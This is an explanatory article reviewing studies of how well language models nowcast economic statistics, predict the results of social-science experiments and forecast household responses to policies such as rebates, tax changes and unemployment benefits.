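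The bets show that a single final nowcast can hide how much a model's estimates varied beforehand. GPT-5's last estimate of March inflation was 3.3%, which was exactly right, but its median estimate in the week before the release was 2.5%, and the middle half of its hourly estimates spanned 0.4 percentage points. An official who asked once that week, at a random hour, could have got a number very different from 3.3%.

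### Did the agents copy the economists?

An agent that searches the web could simply look up someone else's forecast. The instructions even told the agents to gather "expert consensus" along with official data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* includes three checks for copying:

- The agents' final nowcasts were a median of 0.42 units away from the Bloomberg consensus, measured in typical surprises. The gap stayed at around half a unit from two weeks before the release until the last few hours, whereas a copier's gap would shrink.
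- For GDP and consumer prices, changes in the agents' nowcasts from one day to the next had little to do with changes in the consensus or the Federal Reserve nowcasts. The median correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.11.
- GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster within a day of the Federal Reserve banks' updates.

So the agents weren't just repeating published forecasts, but they may still have relied on them. If an agent started from the consensus and adjusted it erratically, its forecasts would differ from the consensus and the noise would hide the correlation. The researchers argue that the agents couldn't find the Bloomberg consensus because it is available only on a paid terminal. But for a later round of the test, the researchers took that same consensus from Investing.com, a website that GPT-5 also cited occasionally.

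GPT-5 seems to make erratic adjustments. The researchers collected its written explanations for the summer of 2026 and found 604 that contained both a calculation they could check and a forecast. The arithmetic was nearly always right, but the forecast differed from the calculated result in 69.5% of cases. In one example, GPT-5 started with GDP of $24,066 billion and growth of 1.3% at an annual rate. It applied the whole year's growth to one quarter and got $24,379 billion. Then, citing mixed signals, it chose to "shave modestly" and answered $24,050 billion, which is below the starting level and implies that the economy would shrink.

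### The summer of 2026

The researchers repeated the test on figures released between 9 July and 7 August 2026, and this time GPT-5 scored −0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 alone and −0.055 with a financial analysis tool. They also tested a team of Claude agents. One agent researched each figure, another checked it independently and a third reconciled the two estimates. The team scored +0.020, the only positive result.

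Rewriting the score in terms of two quantities helps explain why. The first, κ, is the size of the price moves that an agent's nowcasts imply, relative to the actual moves. The second, φ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the implied and actual moves line up. The score becomes:

Score = (2κφ − κ²) / (2 + κ² − 2κφ)

The score is positive only if κ is less than 2φ, so the more an agent differs from the consensus, the more it must tend to be right about the direction. The team met this condition, with κ = 0.10 and φ = 0.25. Claude alone had κ = 0.34 and φ = −0.08. Because its φ was negative, its score could not have been positive however little it differed from the consensus.

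GPT-5 was right about the direction of surprises as often as the team was, 54% of the time, but the surprises it predicted were about three times as large, so it would have scored higher by repeating the consensus. The team's lead over Claude alone on this score was not statistically significant. Producing one set of nowcasts took about fifteen minutes and an average of 173 web searches.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But GPT-5's earlier tie is not conclusive, because the same model did noticeably worse in the summer, a few months later.

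### Why the two live tests disagree

ChatMacro's headline result was that a model could barely forecast at all, while LiveMacroEval's was that a model matched professional forecasters. ChatMacro tested GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, and LiveMacroEval tested GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GPT-4 Turbo also had to rely on its training data, while the newer agents could read the latest statistics.

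The two studies also scored forecasts from different times. Alam and colleagues averaged all the forecasts the model made during a month for that month's figure. LiveMacroEval's main score uses the last nowcast before the release. Consumer price figures are released around the middle of the following month, and by then an agent can look up petrol prices for the whole month being forecast.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. Access to data clearly doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though. Qwen3-80B could search the web but kept its estimate of March inflation between 2.6% and 2.7% while energy prices were pushing the actual rate up to 3.3%. The two tests' results differ less on inflation than they do overall. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast was more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo in ChatMacro, and it earned more than all four agents in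 LiveMacroEval's betting.

Neither test gives much reason to trust forecasts for a year ahead, the horizon that matters for most policies. LiveMacroEval covers only the current or just-completed month or quarter. ChatMacro's twelve-month forecasts were the stale ones, but they came from an old model with no current data. Skill at nowcasting may not carry over to longer horizons, because forecasting gets much harder further ahead. In the backtest by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, PaLM's MSE rose from 0.39 for the current quarter to 7.87 for four quarters later, while the professionals' rose from 0.29 to 13.79. Four quarters ahead, both were typically off by about 3 or 4 percentage points, though the period included some unusually turbulent years.

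### Reading a country report

Economists also have to judge written analysis, and models have had some success at this. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes regular reports on its members' economies. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, gave several OpenAI models 543 of these reports from 2016–2024 and asked how well each report covered the links between the financial system and the wider economy. They compared the models' answers with those of economists who had filled in the same questionnaire.

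For the 2024 reports, the more advanced models agreed with the economists on 76–81% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report used a particular kind of indicator. The models also rated each report from 1 to 4, and they agreed with the economists on whether it deserved at least a 3 in 71–75% of cases for 2024 and 44–74% for 2022 and 2023.

The models rated the reports too highly. When OpenAI's o1 gave a 2024 report a high rating, the economists disagreed 29% of the time, though it rarely missed a report that they had rated highly. The models also struggled with open-ended questions that required judgment. Ganum and Atashbar conclude that models can help economists with this kind of work but can't replace them. Because the models were given the reports, the results show how well they read and assess an analysis, but not whether they could have predicted what happened next in those countries.

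### From a nowcast to a policy effect

A model that could nowcast inflation perfectly would correctly answer 4% in the earlier example, where a tariff raises inflation from 3.8% to 4%. It could do this using fuel prices, shop prices and last month's statistics, which already include any effect of the tariff. But the minister needs to know that inflation would have been 3.8% without the tariff, and no website publishes the prices that shops would have charged in that case.

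*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* explains that the Cleveland Fed's nowcast uses only daily oil prices, weekly petrol prices and past inflation. It beat every language model on consumer prices in the betting, but it has no input for tariffs.

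## Can models predict the results of economic experiments?

Randomised experiments, unlike nowcasts, can show whether a model can predict a policy effect, because they measure treatment effects. If a model predicts that a job-search course will raise employment by two percentage points, researchers can test that prediction in a randomised trial of the course.

Researchers can use a model to predict an experiment's results by running the experiment on simulated respondents, or by describing the study to the model and asking how large the effect will be.

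### Famous experiments, simulated people

The economist John Horton was among the first to use language models as simulated participants in economic experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) calls these participants "Homo silicus", a play on Homo economicus, the calculating decision-maker of economic theory. Horton ran several well-known experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

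One experiment was about fairness. In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported that 82% of the people they asked called it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Horton put the scenario to simulated respondents, varying the new price and the respondents' politics. They objected more to larger increases, and those on the left were less tolerant of increases than those on the right.

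In another experiment, on social preferences, players chose among ways to split money with someone else. Horton told some simulated players to care about fairness, some about the total payout and some only about themselves. The most capable version of GPT-3 chose accordingly, while smaller versions mostly did not follow the instruction. In a third experiment, respondents chose how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. Describing one division as the current one made the simulated respondents more likely to choose it, the same status-quo bias the original experiment found in people.

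These matches are weak evidence of forecasting ability because the original experiments are famous. Textbooks and many articles describe them, so GPT-3's training data probably included the results many times. Changing the price of the shovels helps a little, since the 1986 study didn't test every price Horton tried, but anyone who had read it could guess that people would dislike a bigger increase more. Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. In the money game, Horton told the players what to care about, so their choices show that the model can follow an instruction, but not how many real people care about fairness.

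Larger tests on published work raise the same doubt. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an automated test in which GPT-4 picked the correct outcome of 319 published field experiments about 78% of the time. It did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West, perhaps because the training text contained less about those studies or the people in them.

### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

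Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test, published in *Nature* as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, which means they recorded their plans in advance.

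Suppose one of these experiments tested whether reading about the cost of tariffs makes people support them less. (This example is invented.) To predict the result, a researcher would:

1. Give GPT-4 the profile of an American of a certain age, sex, education and political party.
2. Show it the text about tariffs and ask how strongly this person supports them, from 1 to 7.
3. Repeat this for many profiles that together resemble the US population, with and without the text.
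4. Subtract the average answer without the text from the average with it. If the averages are 4.4 and 4.1, the predicted effect is −0.3.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects, and 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and results lie exactly on a rising straight line. The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memorized results are unlikely to explain the main finding.

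The correlations were lower in a second collection, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies (experiments that each test many interventions at once). GPT-4 again did about as well as pooled forecasts, this time from experts.

But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects, and a correlation can't show this error. If three programmes have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 standard deviations and a model predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is twice the true figure. An official can choose the most persuasive of several leaflets from the ranking alone, but needs the size of the effect to decide whether a programme is worth its cost.

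*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two strategies for learning about people from simulated answers. One tries to make the simulation realistic enough to replace human participants. The other collects some human answers and uses them to correct the simulated ones, which gives valid estimates under assumptions that researchers can state. A ministry could use the second strategy by surveying a few hundred people before relying on thousands of simulated people.

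A model can also predict averages well without predicting individuals well, because individual errors can cancel out. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views.

### Asking for the effect directly

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, skipped the simulated people and asked models for the effects themselves. Economists often post a plan on a public registry before they have results. It describes the treatment, the participants and the outcomes, and sometimes includes a detailed "pre-analysis plan" for the statistics. Vivalt built a set of forecasting questions from these documents as follows:

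1. Search for studies that had a detailed plan and whose findings first became public in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 papers qualified.
2. Have Claude Opus 5 write questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra review them, without giving either model the finished papers. This produced 14,103 questions. One asked how much a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something.
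3. Match the questions to numbers in the finished papers. This worked for 5,307 of them, and Vivalt could convert 3,171 of the results to SD.
4. Remove results that weren't treatment effects, poor matches and a few questions of an unusual statistical type. This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The reviewers who judged the matches did not see the models' forecasts.
5. Give each model the plan and the questions, with no web search or other tools, and ask for an average forecast and a range.

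Each backtest used only papers released after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the results were too recent to be in its training data. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 forecast results from all 36 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 forecast results from the 32 released since February, and GPT-6 Astra from the 21 released since May.

All six models can be compared on the 21 papers released since May, which supplied 862 questions:

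| Forecaster | Knowledge cutoff | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | – | 0.0348 |
| Always predict zero | – | 0.0400 |

The better of the two simple baselines, which predicts that every effect in a paper will equal the average effect in the other papers, had an MSE of 0.0348. Astra's MSE was 0.0213, which is 39% lower than that baseline's and 47% lower than the MSE from always predicting zero. Only GPT-5.1 did clearly worse than the other models.

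Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who answer yes. If half the people in a study would have jobs anyway, one SD is 50 percentage points and the median error is about 2.7 points. If only a tenth would, the error is about 1.6 points. These errors are small, but a training programme that raises employment by three points may be a success, and an error of 2.7 points could make it look almost useless or almost twice as effective as it is.

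Some of the forecast error comes from noise in the experiments. A study with a few hundred participants gives a noisy estimate, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would miss the reported one. If the estimate's standard error (the typical size of this noise) is 0.08 SD, a perfect forecast of the true effect would still have an expected squared error of 0.08², or 0.0064. Vivalt therefore subtracted the squared standard error from each squared forecast error in the 19 of 21 papers that gave enough information. In those papers, the correction reduces Astra's MSE from 0.0236 to 0.0145 and the better baseline's from 0.0414 to 0.0323. Astra's MSE is 43% lower than the baseline's before the correction and 55% lower after it.

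Vivalt averages the errors within each paper and then gives papers equal weight. Otherwise two papers, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and admissions to American nursing homes, would dominate the May group because they supply 594 of its 862 questions. But equal weighting gives 19% of the weight to four papers with only one question each. The choice makes little difference to Astra's lead over the better baseline, which is 36% when every question counts equally.

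Repeating the same request changed Astra's forecasts by only 0.011 SD on average. Its forecasts were much more stable than GPT-5's hourly inflation nowcasts, but Astra was rereading the same document, while GPT-5 ran a new web search each time. Different prompts, including one with an instruction to review similar studies, did not systematically improve accuracy.

### Are small errors impressive when effects are small?

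Most experiments in economics find small effects, so predicting zero every time usually gives a small error. Suppose a ministry tests ten programmes, of which eight do nothing and two raise the outcome by 0.3 SD. A forecaster who predicts zero for all ten gets an MSE of (2 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.018, which is lower than Astra's, and a median error of zero, but misses both programmes worth funding.

That is why the comparison with the baselines matters more than the MSE alone. The MSE from predicting zero is the average squared effect, so 0.0400 means the root-mean-square effect in the May group was 0.2 SD. Astra's forecasts cut that squared error by nearly half, which cautious guesses near zero for every study could not do.

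The size of a model's lead depends heavily on a few papers, however. GPT-5.5 beat the better baseline by 57% across all 36 papers, but by only 29% across the 32 released since February. Its MSE was almost the same in both groups. The difference comes from the four January papers, where predicting zero would have given an average MSE of about 0.34 and GPT-5.5's was about 0.03, because it correctly predicted large effects. An official choosing between programmes needs this kind of skill, but four papers are not much evidence that the model has it.

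The average effect in unrelated papers is also a weak benchmark, because an economist asked about cash transfers would look up earlier studies of cash transfers. To approximate this, Vivalt took an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes and predicted each study's result from the average of the others that had measured the same programme's effect on the same outcome. The MSE was 0.095, but effects in that collection were larger, and scaling them to match the May group reduced it to 0.0352. Astra's MSE of 0.0213 is considerably lower, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.116). An economist could also improve on those averages by accounting for how the studies differed.

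### Knowing which results are hard to predict

The models also gave a 10th and a 90th percentile for each effect. For a well-calibrated model, 80% of results should fall between the two. The share was 74.7% to 82.9% for five of the six models, which is statistically consistent with 80%. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, since only 65.3% of results fell within its intervals.

Vivalt finds that the models' errors tended to be larger where their intervals were wider, so the intervals gave some indication of which results were hard to predict. Coverage alone would not show this, because a model could get 80% coverage without much insight by giving equally wide intervals for every study. Vivalt suggests running more experiments on questions where the models' forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a decision.

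The intervals can also affect which programmes look promising. An official choosing programmes for a trial might care more about how well each could turn out than about its average forecast. Ranking the effects by the 90th percentile of their forecasts instead of the mean changes 21% to 40% of the top tenth, depending on the model. Some of the effects that enter the top tenth may do so only because their studies are small and noisy, since the models forecast the reported estimates and not the true effects.

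### Could the models have seen the results?

A paper's findings can become public before its release, because economists present results at seminars, post slides and talk to journalists. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper for which even one finding might have been public too early. Several excluded papers had results that had appeared in seminar or conference abstracts. The models were also asked to report any result they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 papers that qualified, but flagged some in papers that Vivalt had excluded.

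If the results of some papers had leaked anyway, those papers should be among the ones a model forecast best. Vivalt removed each model's best-forecast papers one at a time, up to half the sample. Every model still beat the baseline on the rest, even though this procedure also removes papers the model forecast well without a leak.

The cutoff dates also suggest that leaked results don't explain Astra's accuracy. If they did, Claude Opus 4.6 should have done much worse on the May papers, because its training data ended in August 2025, eight months before Astra's. Its MSE was only slightly higher.

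Five of the 39 plans also included findings from a pilot, a small trial run, which makes forecasting easier. The nursing home plan, for example, reported that responses to applicants differed by race by 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three measures. Giving a model these findings is fair, since a ministry could do the same with its own pilot data. Without the papers that had pilot findings, the May group has 18 papers and 251 questions. Astra's MSE on these is 0.023, against 0.038 for the better baseline, so its lead is about the same.

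Two plans contained statistics from the main study, and Vivalt removed those statistics before asking for forecasts. One of the two plans, for a trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo, is dated May 2026, two years after the experiment was first registered. Researchers who revise a plan that late may already know something about how the study is going, and Vivalt acknowledges that this risk can't be fully ruled out.

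### The best-described studies

Selection is harder to rule out than leaks. Vivalt favoured studies with detailed plans, and the analysis included only about a tenth of the original questions. Most of the others had no matching number in the finished paper. Authors decide which results to report, so the outcomes that the models forecast may differ from those left out.

Among the remaining studies, forecast errors tended to be lower for those with longer plans, even after accounting for which registry the studies came from and whether they had a public pre-analysis plan. The strength of this relationship varied between models and types of plan. Vivalt takes the relationship as a sign that forecasts would improve if researchers described their studies more fully. But studies with long plans may also differ in other ways. A large, well-funded team might write a longer plan and also recruit more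 participants, which would make the result less noisy and so easier to predict. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model full and shortened versions of the same plan.

The plans also contain some of the researchers' expertise. Economists choose a sample size based on how large an effect they need to detect, and some of the plans include those calculations. Others cite effects from earlier studies. Such a plan gives a model information about what specialists consider plausible. A finance minister's two-line proposal for a new tax credit wouldn't include that information.

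### Models and human experts

Economists have been collecting human forecasts of this kind for several years. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers describe a study and invite others to predict the result, usually in a survey that takes 5 to 20 minutes. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects, which were posted between 2020 and 2024 and attracted 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

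The forecasters overestimated effects on average, as GPT-4 did, but their average forecast was quite predictive of the result. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the field of the study didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt's models, by contrast, gave wider intervals for the results they forecast less well, though the two studies measured confidence differently.

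Multiplying forecasts that are too large by a number below 1, known as shrinking, can make them more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. The newer models' forecasts need only a little shrinking. In the May group, an extra 0.10 SD in Astra's forecast went with an extra 0.086 SD in the reported effect, and the figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were similar.

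These results do not show that the models beat the experts, because the two studies cover different years and different experiments. People on the platform also answered a short survey, while the models read the full plan and could write tens of thousands of words of reasoning. Vivalt gives no human forecasts for the 1,459 questions. The direct comparisons come from Ashokkumar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, mostly on survey experiments.

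Matching experts may not be a high standard either. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) re-examined five studies in which scientists had predicted the results of behavioural experiments, and found that simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect" did at least as well. Vivalt's models beat a similar rule comfortably, but on different experiments. Giving experts and models the same experimental plans before the results are known would settle how they compare.

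### Phone bans, tutors and nursing homes

Of the 39 papers that qualified, 37 describe experiments with some form of randomisation. These cover topics including maths tutoring in Sierra Leone, encouragement for job seekers, savings and health in Kenya, and opinions about breaking up large companies. The other two papers examine school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps. They compare changes over time in places with and without the policy, much as Card and Krueger did for the minimum wage.

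Several of these are close to what governments do, and a ministry could reasonably consult a model when planning a tutoring scheme or a benefit letter. But the sample is small, and it favours interventions that researchers can give to some people and withhold from others. It contains no tariff, interest rate change or national stimulus payment. A separate test, HouseholdBench, covers forecasts of how households respond to such policies. The one study of taxpayers in Vivalt's sample is about appeals against property tax bills, not what happens when the tax changes. Effects measured in an experiment also may not hold when a whole country adopts the treatment.

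## Can models predict how households respond to a policy?

The effect of a stimulus payment depends largely on how much of it people spend. A household's marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar that it spends. Suppose a government sends $1,000 to each of 100 million households. The payments directly add $20 billion to spending if households spend 20% of the money, and $60 billion if they spend 60%. Similarly, the revenue from a tax rise depends on whether people work less or report less income, and the cost of longer unemployment benefits depends on whether people take longer to find jobs.

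Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026), in *HouseholdBench*, tested models on such policies using records of what real households did and said.

### Thirty-two tasks from six surveys

HouseholdBench, released in October 2026, uses six US surveys with 21.7 million observations in total. The surveys cover spending, income, work, housing and expectations about the economy, and all but the census follow the same people over time. In a typical task, a model gets a household's profile and earlier answers, along with recent national statistics, and predicts the household's next answer. Each task tests a model on up to 200 households.

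Eighteen of the 32 tasks are baseline tasks, which involve no particular policy. The other 14, called policy-response tasks, add a policy change, a shock such as a job loss, or a hypothetical scenario.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 language models, eight from OpenAI and Anthropic and five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared these with the no-change baseline and with gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the trees separately for each task, on up to 400,000 past observations, but did not train the language models for the tasks.

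The score for numerical answers is the relative mean absolute error (relative MAE):

Relative MAE = (sum of the model's absolute errors) / (sum of the no-change baseline's absolute errors)

Here is an invented example with three households:

| Spending last quarter | Spending this quarter | Model's forecast | Baseline's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4,500 | $4,200 | $500 | $300 |
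| $6,000 | $5,800 | $6,100 | $200 | $300 |
| $5,000 | $6,000 | $5,100 | $1,000 | $900 |

The model's errors add up to $1,500 and the baseline's to $1,700, so the relative MAE is 0.88. A value below 1 means the model's average error is smaller than the baseline's.

### Better than no change, worse than trained trees

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had a relative MAE of 0.878 across the numerical tasks, meaning its error was 12.2% lower than the baseline's. On the policy-response tasks alone, its error was 13.6% lower. The table shows relative MAE for selected forecasters.

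| Forecaster | All numerical tasks | Baseline tasks | Policy-response tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.43 |

The trees did best overall, but they had trained on data that a ministry planning a new policy would lack, such as other households' records from the same rebate in the rebate task. Fable came close without any task-specific training, with an average rank of 3.8 across all 32 tasks, against 3.4 for the trees.

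Most models also beat the baseline on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a person will be employed next month. They did not beat it on tasks where people stated probabilities, such as the chance of losing their job. In the baseline tasks of this kind, 27% of answers exactly repeated the person's previous answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better than the baseline when people changed their answers, but their errors from predicting changes that didn't happen outweighed this gain.

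Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results. Accuracy did not drop noticeably on data released after 16 February 2026, which is past the knowledge cutoff of most of the models. Fable's cutoff is in June, so Huang and colleagues also checked 454 observations released since July and again found no large drop. A model is also less likely to have memorised one household's grocery bill than the national inflation rate. But the records of past rebates and benefit extensions are all years old, so they can't be checked this way, and the training data probably include published studies of those policies.

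### Rebates, job losses and benefits

The rebate task covers the tax rebates the US government sent out in 2001. A model is given a household's income, the rebates it received and its spending in up to three earlier quarters, then predicts its spending over the latest three months. One household is a 48-year-old widow with an income of $28,500 who received a $300 rebate. Her spending rose from $4,046 to $4,643.

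The stimulus task does the same for the 2008 payments. In one example, a 66-year-old woman in the rural Midwest received $600, and her spending fell from $4,994 to $3,802.

In the job-loss task, which uses records from 1968 to 1992, models predict how much a household will spend on food in the year after a job loss. The task also includes some households in which nobody lost a job. In other tasks, models predict what displaced workers earn in their next job and whether their partners work more.

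Models overestimated most on the policy-response tasks as a group, predicting stronger responses than households reported. The clearest example is a survey question about a hypothetical permanent 10% rise in income. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of the gain, but Fable, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30% to 40%. In economic theory, households should spend most of a permanent gain, so the models may be combining that theory with what they learned about how people behave. People may also spend more of a real rise than they say they would.

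The unemployment insurance task uses monthly records from 2008 to 2014, when the maximum length of benefits varied between states and over time. A model reads how many weeks of benefits are available and predicts whether an unemployed person will be employed, still unemployed or out of the labour force a month later. The three models greatly overestimated how many people would stay unemployed. They did the same in a similar task without the benefit rules, predicting that 94% to 100% of workers would stay unemployed when only half did. In both tasks, they failed to predict any of the exits from the labour force. This is a serious gap for this policy, because longer benefits may affect whether people keep looking for work.

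### Spending after a rebate and the effect of a rebate

A model can predict a household's spending after a rebate without knowing what the rebate did. Imagine a household that receives $600 and spends $5,150 in the next three months. Without the payment it would have spent $5,000, so the policy effect is $150, a quarter of the payment. Now compare two forecasters:

| | Forecast with payment | Forecast without payment | Error in spending | Predicted effect |
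|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | $5,150 | $5,150 | $0 | $0 |
| Forecaster B | $5,650 | $5,500 | $500 | $150 |

HouseholdBench would give a perfect score to forecaster A, who predicts that the payment changes nothing, and a low score to forecaster B, who predicts its effect exactly.

Household spending also varies so much that the effect of a rebate is hard to see. The Midwestern woman's spending fell by $1,192 in the quarter when she received $600, but the payment is unlikely to have caused the fall. In another task, a 72-year-old woman spent $22,364 in one quarter, nearly all of it on durable goods, and $4,527 in the next. The no-change baseline would have predicted another $22,364. A model can beat that forecast just by recognising that people rarely buy a car every quarter. Such general knowledge could account for much of the models' success on the spending tasks, with or without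 a policy.

A better test would be to have a model predict each household's spending with and without the payment, then average the differences. Researchers could compare that average with a credible estimate of the payment's effect. Such estimates exist for the 2001 rebates because the government sent them out in a nearly random order, based on digits of taxpayers' Social Security numbers. Economists could therefore compare households that were paid earlier with similar ones paid later. Huang and colleagues modelled their rebate task on a 2006 study of this kind by Johnson, Parker and Souleles, but they score predictions of the level of spending rather than the rebate's effect on it.

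Some of their other tasks come closer to testing whether a model can predict an effect. In one, people had said how much they would pay for a home at one mortgage rate and then at a rate two percentage points higher or lower. The model sees the first answer and predicts the second, so its score directly reflects how well it predicts people's response to the rate change, though only for an imaginary purchase.

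### Training a small model on household data

Huang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 100,702 household answers from the 18 baseline tasks. They left out the policy-response tasks because a government considering a new policy would have no data on how households respond to it.

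On the numerical baseline tasks, fine-tuning reduced the model's relative MAE from 1.14 to 1.00. Averaging 16 predictions per household reduced it further to 0.87, slightly better than Fable's 0.89.

Fine-tuning also improved the smaller model's forecasts of policy responses, but not enough to make them useful. Its relative MAE on these tasks fell from 1.43 to 1.30, and to 1.13 with averaging, but assuming that the policy had no effect would still have been more accurate. Fine-tuning made the larger Qwen3.6-27B's forecasts worse, raising its relative MAE from 1.04 to 1.18. Learning how households usually behave therefore doesn't reliably teach a model to predict how they will respond to a policy.

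### Would people earn less if taxes rose?

Economists summarise responses to income tax with the elasticity of taxable income:

Elasticity = (% change in taxable income) / (% change in the share of each extra dollar kept after tax)

If a person's marginal tax rate rises from 22% to 27%, they keep 73 cents of an extra dollar instead of 78, a fall of 6.4%. If they respond by reporting 2% less income, the elasticity is about 0.3.

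In *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?*, DeBacker and Ghenis (2026) asked models to play taxpayers, such as a 35-year-old software engineer earning $95,000, whose tax rate was about to change by five points. The models chose one of five answers, ranging from a fall in income of at least 10% to a rise of at least 10%. GPT-4o's answers implied an average elasticity of taxable income of 0.364, close to the 0.25 and 0.40 reported by two well-known empirical studies. Answers from the smaller GPT-4o-mini implied an average of 1.280, which would make tax rises look far less effective at raising revenue.

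GPT-4o's average elasticity is less convincing than it looks. In 80.5% of its answers, income stayed about the same, so the remaining fifth must have had an average elasticity of almost 1.9. Those elasticities depend on the number assigned to each answer, and DeBacker and Ghenis counted "10% or more" as 15%. The published estimates are also well known, so GPT-4o may have learned roughly what the average should be. In DeBacker and Ghenis's regressions for GPT-4o, higher income goes with a slightly smaller elasticity, although they say that the models correctly show richer taxpayers responding more.

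They also used simulated participants to rerun a 2024 laboratory experiment in which people chose how many hours to work under different taxes. Replacing a tax whose rate jumped from 25% to 50% with a flat tax raised hours worked by 8.3% among human participants and 9.5% among simulated ones. The two results match well, but the experiment had simple rules and a clear best choice, while real taxpayers may not know their marginal rate.

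### What people expect to happen

How households respond to a policy depends partly on what they expect, so several studies have tried to simulate people's economic expectations. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to imitate British households in the Bank of England's inflation survey. They chose this old model because its training data end in September 2021, before the inflation surge that followed.

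Anesti and colleagues gave a language model the profiles of real survey participants and the latest inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. In February 2023, for instance, food inflation was 17% and energy inflation was 88%. The simulated answers tracked the survey's averages at short horizons, but this is less impressive because the prompt contained most of the information needed to work out current inflation. The answers also reproduced some differences between income groups and between renters and owners. Like real people, the model gave too much weight to food prices. But its answers matched those of individual participants only weakly, and the researchers conclude that it had no consistent understanding of how inflation works.

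*Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) compared several models and found that some overestimated inflation, as American consumers do. Giving the models information about the likely path of inflation changed their forecasts by varying amounts. But as Anesti and colleagues point out, lookahead bias is hard to rule out in studies of this kind. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) compared simulated answers with US consumer surveys from 2018 to 2023. According to Huang and colleagues, both studies test only how people say they would respond to information or hypothetical policies.

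Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, came closer to asking about policy effects. They created 6,032 simulated households from the profiles of people in a 2024 survey, along with 435 simulated experts. Each forecast inflation and unemployment twice, with and without one of four shocks:

- a $30 rise in the oil price
- a half-point rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate
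- a large programme of defence spending
- a one-point rise in income tax for a year

Subtracting one forecast from the other gives the effect that each simulated respondent expects. Lin and colleagues compared these effects with the answers real people gave in an earlier experiment. As in that experiment, the simulated experts mostly gave textbook answers and the simulated households disagreed more. Removing people's earlier expectations from the profiles worsened the results more than removing any other part the researchers tested.

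The simulation tests whether a model can reproduce people's beliefs about a tax rise, which may be wrong. The original experiment was published in 2022, so its findings could have been in the models' training data even though the simulation was set in 2024.

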